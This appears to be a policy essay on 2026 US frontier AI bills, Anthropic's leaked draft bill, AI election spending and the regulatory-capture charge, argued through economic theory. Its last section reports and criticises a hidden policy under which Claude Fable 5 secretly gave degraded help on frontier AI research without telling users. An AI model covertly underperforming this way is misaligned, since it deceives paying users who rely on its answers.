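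On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader package, the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would have to publish model cards, maintain frameworks for managing risk, undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and keep assessing catastrophic risks. The heaviest duties would fall on the largest developers.

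The act would add the independent audits that SB 53 lacks and apply them in every state. In return, states would lose their own frontier AI laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, apparently including this one, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no sign of a vote since.

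### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was an attempt to turn the company's Advanced AI Framework into law. In July, while announcing a political donation, Anthropic (2026) had called the framework the strongest policy proposal from any leading developer or policymaker, and had said that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates, however, quickly found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

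*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. Both texts require independent evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but they differ on three important points.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act as an evaluator | Evaluators who meet licensing requirements | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
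| How the government can block a model | More easily than under the draft, by Hashim's account | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| What happens to state law | Overrides state laws on frontier AI but leaves others, such as child safety laws | Does much the same, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The draft allowed evaluators to take payment from the developer they examined, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Even if a strict evaluator and a lenient one charged the same price, a developer would have an obvious reason to hire the lenient one.

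An evaluator that discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. To block the model, the department would then have to make its own case to a federal court. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. No other agency or official could suspend the model.

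The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", objected that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thought the limits on states would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model.

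Hashim's other main complaint was that the draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, and states could no longer fill the gap. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, it had asked that regulators be able to update rules as AI advanced.

Parts of Anthropic's draft were stronger than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised its rules on developers' security and said it handled two dangers better than the House bill did, failures to contain a model and AI that automates AI research. But he thought the timing made the draft's weaknesses worse. Obernolte and Trahan had written their first draft before the Hugging Face break-in and that summer's other incidents, when there was less political support for strict rules. Anthropic was still circulating its draft after those incidents.

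The Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the government had used export control powers to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hashim thought the draft reflected this experience and was the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious administration.

### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered the critics within days. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of Cimino's statement and disputes it point by point.

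Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, so the company had shared a draft with a few of them. The draft didn't include everything the company wanted to become law. He said Anthropic believed that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and even then narrowly. His biggest concession was that the draft's wording on this preemption was "not precise enough", and he said the company would clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that constrained neither state nor federal regulation.

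He conceded less about blocking models. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard to guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to the way officials can already ask a court to act on urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. But he agreed that the standard should not be so strict that nobody could use the power when needed. The risk thresholds came from California law, and he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

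Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplaces because a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. He noted that even American workplace law lets officials obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, particularly since its only information from inside the company might come from an evaluator the company had chosen. He acknowledged that the government could abuse this power. His preferred procedure would limit that danger only if courts reviewed each order quickly, because a developer could lose a lot of business from even a week's mistaken suspension.

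Amodei replied on 7 December, after Bullock had written that it was time to judge Anthropic by its actions. He said the text was less than a first draft of a bill and that his team had gone further than he intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He took responsibility for two mistakes: making the text look like a complete bill and writing the preemption clause too broadly. He said he had not read the text because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a serious attempt, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington talking to legislators, and he compared this to his work on SB 1047.

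The explanation is consistent with Cimino's but doesn't address the criticism of the self-certified evaluators or the court procedure. The congressional offices also couldn't have known how little attention Amodei had given the text. They had reason to treat it as something Anthropic would accept, and a text can influence negotiations even if its author calls it a sketch.

Amodei's post had nearly 1.9 million views by the next morning. Some readers also questioned why the head of a private AI company was designing American law at all. Amodei said he would be personally involved in lobbying for strong rules over the coming months. Anthropic does not seem to have published a revised draft, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced the original draft.

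### Money for elections

Developers and their executives have also paid for political campaigns over AI regulation, largely through super PACs. These American political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate their spending with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law in place of state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network sent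 more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog thinks this breaks disclosure rules.

Anthropic has supported the opposing network, Public First, through Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded it. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the February gift as money for a group that backs candidates, but Anthropic says neither gift can be used to influence an election.

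That restriction matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for the group's public education and policy work, the group can spend other donors' money on elections. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns (the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)).

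Meta set up its own political groups to focus on state elections and had put about $65 million into them by February 2026. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California covers Meta's home state, while the American Technology Excellence Project works elsewhere through one group for Republicans and another for Democrats. Meta said it wanted to elect state politicians who were friendly to AI and opposed a patchwork of state rules. Unlike Anthropic, it spent company money directly on elections.

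### What the money achieved

The two networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against Bores by February, when Public First's Democratic arm began supporting him with $450,000, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The networks eventually spent a combined total of more than $20 million supporting or opposing him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an author of the RAISE Act, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation.

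After that, both sides became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He attributes this caution partly to public anger about data centres and jobs.

The Leading the Future and Public First networks therefore did not spend against each other in the November general election in any of the competitive races that White (2026) describes in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The closest case was in North Carolina, where a different pro-regulation group, the Guardrails Alliance, opposed a Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in her primary.

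| Race in 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First or another group for stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | None reported | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st, House | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
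| Colorado 8th, House | None reported | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd, House | None reported | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost |

The South Carolina figure is Stan's; White puts AI spending there at nearly $4.1 million.

Leading the Future lost its most expensive general election race, and Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But the table fits a simpler explanation, that Republicans did badly. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including Public First's candidate in Alabama. Colorado voters may have removed Evans without knowing or caring what he thought about AI.

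Success rates are misleading too, because the networks put much of their money into safe seats. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency groups went undefeated in races they were always going to win. Supporting a candidate who is sure to win may still get donors a hearing in Congress, even if it doesn't change who sits there. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Altman, whose company's president had helped fund the group, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

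## Testing the charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the presidential adviser David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and that he said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

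Others had made the same charge since 2023. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were spreading fear of human extinction to get laws that would damage it. The same week, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture.

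In 2026 critics added an argument about timing. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Many of those models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

The strongest version of the charge doesn't require anybody to lie. A developer that warns of catastrophe also makes its product sound powerful. Legislators who believe the warning need expert help, and the people with the expertise mostly work for developers. The developer then recommends rules that resemble its existing practices, and its lawyers and safety staff can satisfy those rules more easily than a new company could. Anthropic's part in reshaping SB 1047 and its draft federal bill both fit this account.

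### The replies

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds that protect start-ups, could benefit the whole industry. He compared disclosure to food and medicine labels. He also thought modest rules now would make a harsh reaction later less likely, and cited nuclear power as an industry that had suffered one.

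Amodei added a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. That is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but a weaker one for those that train competing models.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, told Ng in reply that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the danger, which hardly fits a conspiracy by large technology companies. The dates also count against the 2026 version of the charge. Chinese competition may have made the developers keener on legislation, but it can't explain why they started worrying. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a blog post of February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a public statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, about 20 months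 before the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with its R1 model.

A company can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the rule that suits it best, so knowing whether it is sincere does less to settle the charge of regulatory capture than either side tends to assume. The critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Ng invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving its models away when LeCun worked there. A more useful test is which rules would enrich the companies that support them.

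### How a rule can pay the companies it binds

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A few companies put more effort into influencing a rule because each has a great deal at stake, while millions of customers each lose a little and don't notice. The companies want subsidies, help in fixing prices, barriers to new competitors, and restrictions on substitutes. For example, Stigler wrote that butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine. In AI, the comparable substitutes are open-weight models.

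Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, supposedly to protect roads. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks could hardly compete. Both patterns suggest that organised interests influenced the limits.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in the federal government, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules so often come with a moral argument. Baptists in the American South wanted the state to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the ban because it closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and politicians could please both groups by voting for the ban. In June 2023, the investor Marc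 Andreessen applied the story to AI, with the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. He didn't discuss at any length the possibility that one company might be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

Commercial support for a rule is poor evidence against it, since in Yandle's story the bootleggers' agreement doesn't weaken the Baptists' reasons. The commercial interest is easier to see in a rule's details. After 1977 the American government required new coal-fired power stations to clean the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned western coal that contained very little. A plain limit on emissions, which power stations could have met by switching to western coal, would often have been cheaper. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), attributed the requirement to an alliance between environmentalists and eastern producers of higher-sulphur coal.

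*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a company profits from a burden that it also bears. Selling at a loss to drive out competitors is expensive, and it is profitable only if they leave. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable even if they all stay in the market because, as Salop and Scheffman point out, it is better to compete against high-cost companies than low-cost ones.

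Their condition follows from the formula for a company's profit, (P − A) × Q, where P is its price, A its average cost and Q the quantity it sells. If a rule raises both the price and the average cost, profit on the same quantity changes by (rise in P − rise in A) × Q, so the company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, a later paper, describes the underlying model as one dominant company facing many small ones, and notes that consumers may be worse or better off.

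The small companies' higher costs push up the price. The economist Oliver Williamson had described such a case in 1968, based on the dispute between coal companies and a miners' union that led to the Supreme Court's *Pennington* ruling. Suppose, with invented figures, that every mine produces coal for $10 a ton. Labour makes up half the cost at small mines and a quarter at large, mechanised ones. If the union and the large companies impose a 20% wage increase on the whole industry, costs rise by $1 a ton at small mines and by 50 cents at large ones. If the small mines' costs set the market price, it rises by $1, and the large companies earn 50 cents more on each ton they still sell.

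### A $10 million duty

Suppose a law like SB 53 costs every company it covers $10 million a year in tests, reports and legal advice, regardless of size.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.05% |
| Medium-sized | $600 million | 1.7% |
| Start-up below SB 53's revenue threshold | Under $500 million | None |

A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would still have some lighter duties under the act, but not the expensive ones.

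The medium-sized company pays a share of its revenue 33 times as large as the large developer's, which looks like evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. The large developer also has to raise its price by only a little more than 0.05%, or 50 cents on a bill of $1,000, to offset what it pays. A developer that already does the required work needs an even smaller increase. Anthropic was already doing it when it praised SB 53 for levelling the playing field.

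But there is little reason to expect the price to rise. The coal wage increased the cost of every ton, so small mines had to charge more. The $10 million is a fixed cost, the same however many customers a developer serves, so the medium-sized company can still profit by undercutting the large one. A fixed cost raises prices only if it drives a company out of the market or keeps one from entering. Start-ups below the threshold pay nothing, and few companies would abandon a fast-growing market over 1.7% of their revenue. Open-weight models, which probably do a good deal to hold prices down, are mostly beyond the law's reach. Once a model's weights are public, American companies can run it whether or not its Chinese developer has published a report for California.

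SB 53 might do some damage at its $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up that grows from $499 million in revenue to $501 million would face new costs of about 2% of its revenue, and might sell itself to a larger company instead. That is a reason to phase the duties in, but larger companies pursuing regulatory capture would gain little from it.

Some other policies fit the theory much better. A law that let officials delay each release for months would hurt a start-up with one product more than a company with ten. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China raise costs for Chinese developers but not for American ones. Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report of February 2026 that it had advised policymakers extensively on such export controls for years, and that preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states may reduce the risk from AI. Anthropic has both a commercial reason and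 a security reason to support export controls, so its support can't show which matters more to the company.

### What each motive predicts

A developer seeking an advantage and one seeking safety would both support some regulation, but they would ask for different details. Anthropic (2026) gave its fullest account of the regulation it wants in its Advanced AI Framework, published that June. The table compares the framework and the company's other positions with the positions each motive would produce.

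| Detail of the law | A developer seeking an advantage would want | A developer seeking safety would want | What Anthropic has asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | None for smaller competitors | Exemptions only for models too weak to be dangerous | Exemptions for companies with little revenue and modest research spending |
| Thresholds | Low enough to catch challengers | Based on what a model can do, and easy to update | Computing power plus company size for now; perhaps capability later |
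| Licences | Licences for developers that newcomers struggle to get | Licences wherever they keep out incompetence | In June, possible licences for evaluators; in October, self-certification |
| Outside inspection of itself | None, or by an inspector it chooses | Independent inspection with published results | Inspection with published results; in October, by evaluators the developer pays |
| Stricter state laws | A weak federal law that overrides them | No override unless the federal law is at least as strict | In June, almost exactly that; in October, a broader override |

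Anthropic's position on exemptions is the best evidence against Sacks's version of the charge. Under its framework, the duties would apply only to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A well-funded start-up with no sales could meet the spending test, but a fixed cost of $10 million would be at most 1% of its research budget. A company trying to crush smaller competitors would also be unlikely to propose fines that rise with worldwide revenue, as Anthropic does. A 1% fine would cost the $20 billion developer $200 million and the $600 million developer $6 million.

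Someone concerned only with safety would not choose quite this exemption either. A small company can train a dangerous model, particularly as training gets cheaper, and Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense. Exempting small companies looks like a political compromise that weakens the rules whether their purpose is safety or regulatory capture.

Some of the framework's security proposals would be awkward for developers of open-weight models. Anthropic wants covered developers to protect their weights from theft, which makes little sense for a company that publishes them. It also suggests that an agency might, in extreme cases, require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which the developer can't do once other people have downloaded the weights. There are real safety reasons for both proposals, since nobody can recall a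 dangerous open-weight model, but they would burden Anthropic's cheapest competitors more than Anthropic. Anthropic would also clearly benefit commercially from the framework's proposed channels for developers to report distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model.

Licences for developers would be the classic barrier to entry. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, though he wanted to spare smaller companies. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If OpenAI had planned to use licences against its competitors, it dropped the plan just as the competition grew stronger. The licences Anthropic suggested would apply to the people who inspect developers, and would not directly stop anyone from selling a model.

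Inspection is riskier for a developer than making statements about safety, because the inspector may disagree with it in public. Anthropic claimed in its February Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) published the original review in May along with an updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make. A company using safety purely as a sales pitch would be unlikely to invite such a review, though a developer used to inspection may also expect it to be harder on competitors. Anthropic has supported compulsory audits in Illinois and outside evaluations of models in Massachusetts, both of which would apply to Anthropic itself.

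Between June and October, Anthropic's positions on evaluators and state law moved closer to its own interests, though it later promised to narrow the override. OpenAI asked to follow a single set of rules and supported limited liability in Illinois. Both positions fit an ordinary wish to save money, and neither would hurt start-ups in particular.

### Capture through weak rules

Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, while the safety groups that criticised its draft bill feared there would be too little. Both complaints can be about capture. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected it to protect the companies from hostile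 legislation.

A developer can profit from a weak law even if no competitor loses anything. Suppose three states are each about to require audits that would cost it $15 million a year. A federal law that overrides all three and costs it $10 million a year would save it $35 million a year. Salop and Scheffman's condition is irrelevant here, since every other large developer may save the same amount. The industry as a whole gains, but people lose the protection that stricter audits would have given them.

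In June Anthropic had warned against much of what critics later found in its October draft. The framework describes "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Anthropic also wrote that complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from liability, and that courts should resolve any ambiguity about preemption in favour of the states. In the October draft Anthropic therefore retreated from its own published standard, which is why critics could identify the gaps so quickly.

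Daniel Carpenter proposed a demanding test for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss. Anyone alleging capture should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended and worked for the change. Anthropic worked for SB 53, but the act requires it to disclose more and gives it no obvious protection from competitors. The October draft comes closer to meeting the test, because it would have replaced some state powers with weaker federal ones. But nobody has introduced it in Congress, so at most it was an attempt at capture.

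The same test applies to companies that oppose regulation. If Congress passed the light national law that Leading the Future's donors want, it would also be moving policy towards the industry. Sacks's charge concerned only the developer that had asked for more rules.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

A company can profit from a rule that also does a great deal of good. DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted restrictions for more than a decade, but in September 1986 it announced its support for international limits. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a year later, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

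CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The substitutes cost considerably more to make, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained unrestricted. A limit on every producer would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont had the research laboratories to develop them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company used regulation as a business strategy. Other accounts put more weight on the growing scientific evidence and on DuPont's fear that the United States would otherwise act alone and restrict only American producers.

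Whatever the motive, the protocol worked. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and in 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. Customers paid more for refrigerants, and those higher prices were part of how the policy worked. Its main weakness was that some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down as well. By then Chemours, a company DuPont had spun off, had a newer refrigerant to sell, and it supported that agreement too.

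People could judge the Montreal Protocol without trusting DuPont. Independent scientists had measured the ozone hole over Antarctica, and governments could count the tonnes of CFCs that each country produced, including DuPont's output. AI regulation lacks an equally good measure, because much of the evidence about the most dangerous models comes from the companies that make them. A self-interested developer therefore has more room to influence which dangers a law covers and what counts as dealing with them.

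DuPont's history is also a reason not to judge companies by whether they support regulation at a given moment. The company opposed limits when it had no good substitute and supported them once it could expect to sell one. Anthropic already had a safety framework and system cards when it endorsed a law requiring them. Its support was therefore less of a sacrifice, but that has no bearing on whether other developers should publish safety frameworks and system cards.

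### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic gave its critics a stronger example on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 for general use. The company had decided that the model should give worse help with some AI research without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the system card's original wording. The restriction applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. When a request about biology or cybersecurity triggered a safeguard, Anthropic visibly sent it to a weaker model. For AI development, it would instead alter the user's prompt or adjust the model so that it answered less effectively. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

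*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions to Anthropic's covert limits. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify "monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called it appalling to lose access to his working tools in such an underhand way.

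Anthropic apologised the next day. In an explanation reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, and that a hidden one could target a narrower set of requests and let the company launch sooner. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

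Anthropic kept the restriction but no longer hides it. Under the policy described in its *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Programmers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to answer. According to the card, the restriction is meant to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate" Anthropic's terms of service, which already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The card also refers to the February Risk Report, where Anthropic worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

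The policy was not an attempt to capture a regulator, because no government was involved. It was closer to the private conduct that Salop and Scheffman originally had in mind, in which a company raises its competitors' costs at some cost to itself. The cost to Anthropic was small if the estimate of 0.03% was right. The harm to the largest competitors was probably small too, since OpenAI and Google have capable models of their own, but smaller developers and academic researchers had fewer alternatives.

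The restriction depends on the subject of the request, so it treats a competitor with excellent safeguards like one with none. If Anthropic were mainly worried about poor safeguards elsewhere, one would expect it to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Anthropic planned to give vetted biologists access to abilities that Fable 5 withholds, but the part of the card on AI development includes no similar arrangement for developers. In Anthropic's defence, software can't determine from a prompt how well the sender protects its own models, and a competitor would have to reveal a good deal to be vetted.

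Anthropic also gave the broader reason that it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, but its own researchers' use of the model contributes to that too. The company responds in the Risk Report that staying at the frontier lets it do safety work and influence others in ways it otherwise could not. Someone who accepts this can regard Anthropic's lead as a safety measure. But then nearly anything that hurts a competitor also counts as safety, and outsiders can no longer tell whether Anthropic is acting for safety or for competitive advantage.

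Even the revised card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards" in a heading. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, accepts that the reasons may have been partly competitive and partly about safety, and considers both legitimate. Most companies would refuse to help competitors copy their product. The hidden version was much harder to defend, because paying customers could have based their research on answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

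It is unclear whether the restriction still applies. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Its summary gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects and does not mention AI development.

Users would have struggled to detect the hidden limits themselves, since a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary poor one. They learned of the limits because Anthropic had disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the kind of document it had wanted the law to require.
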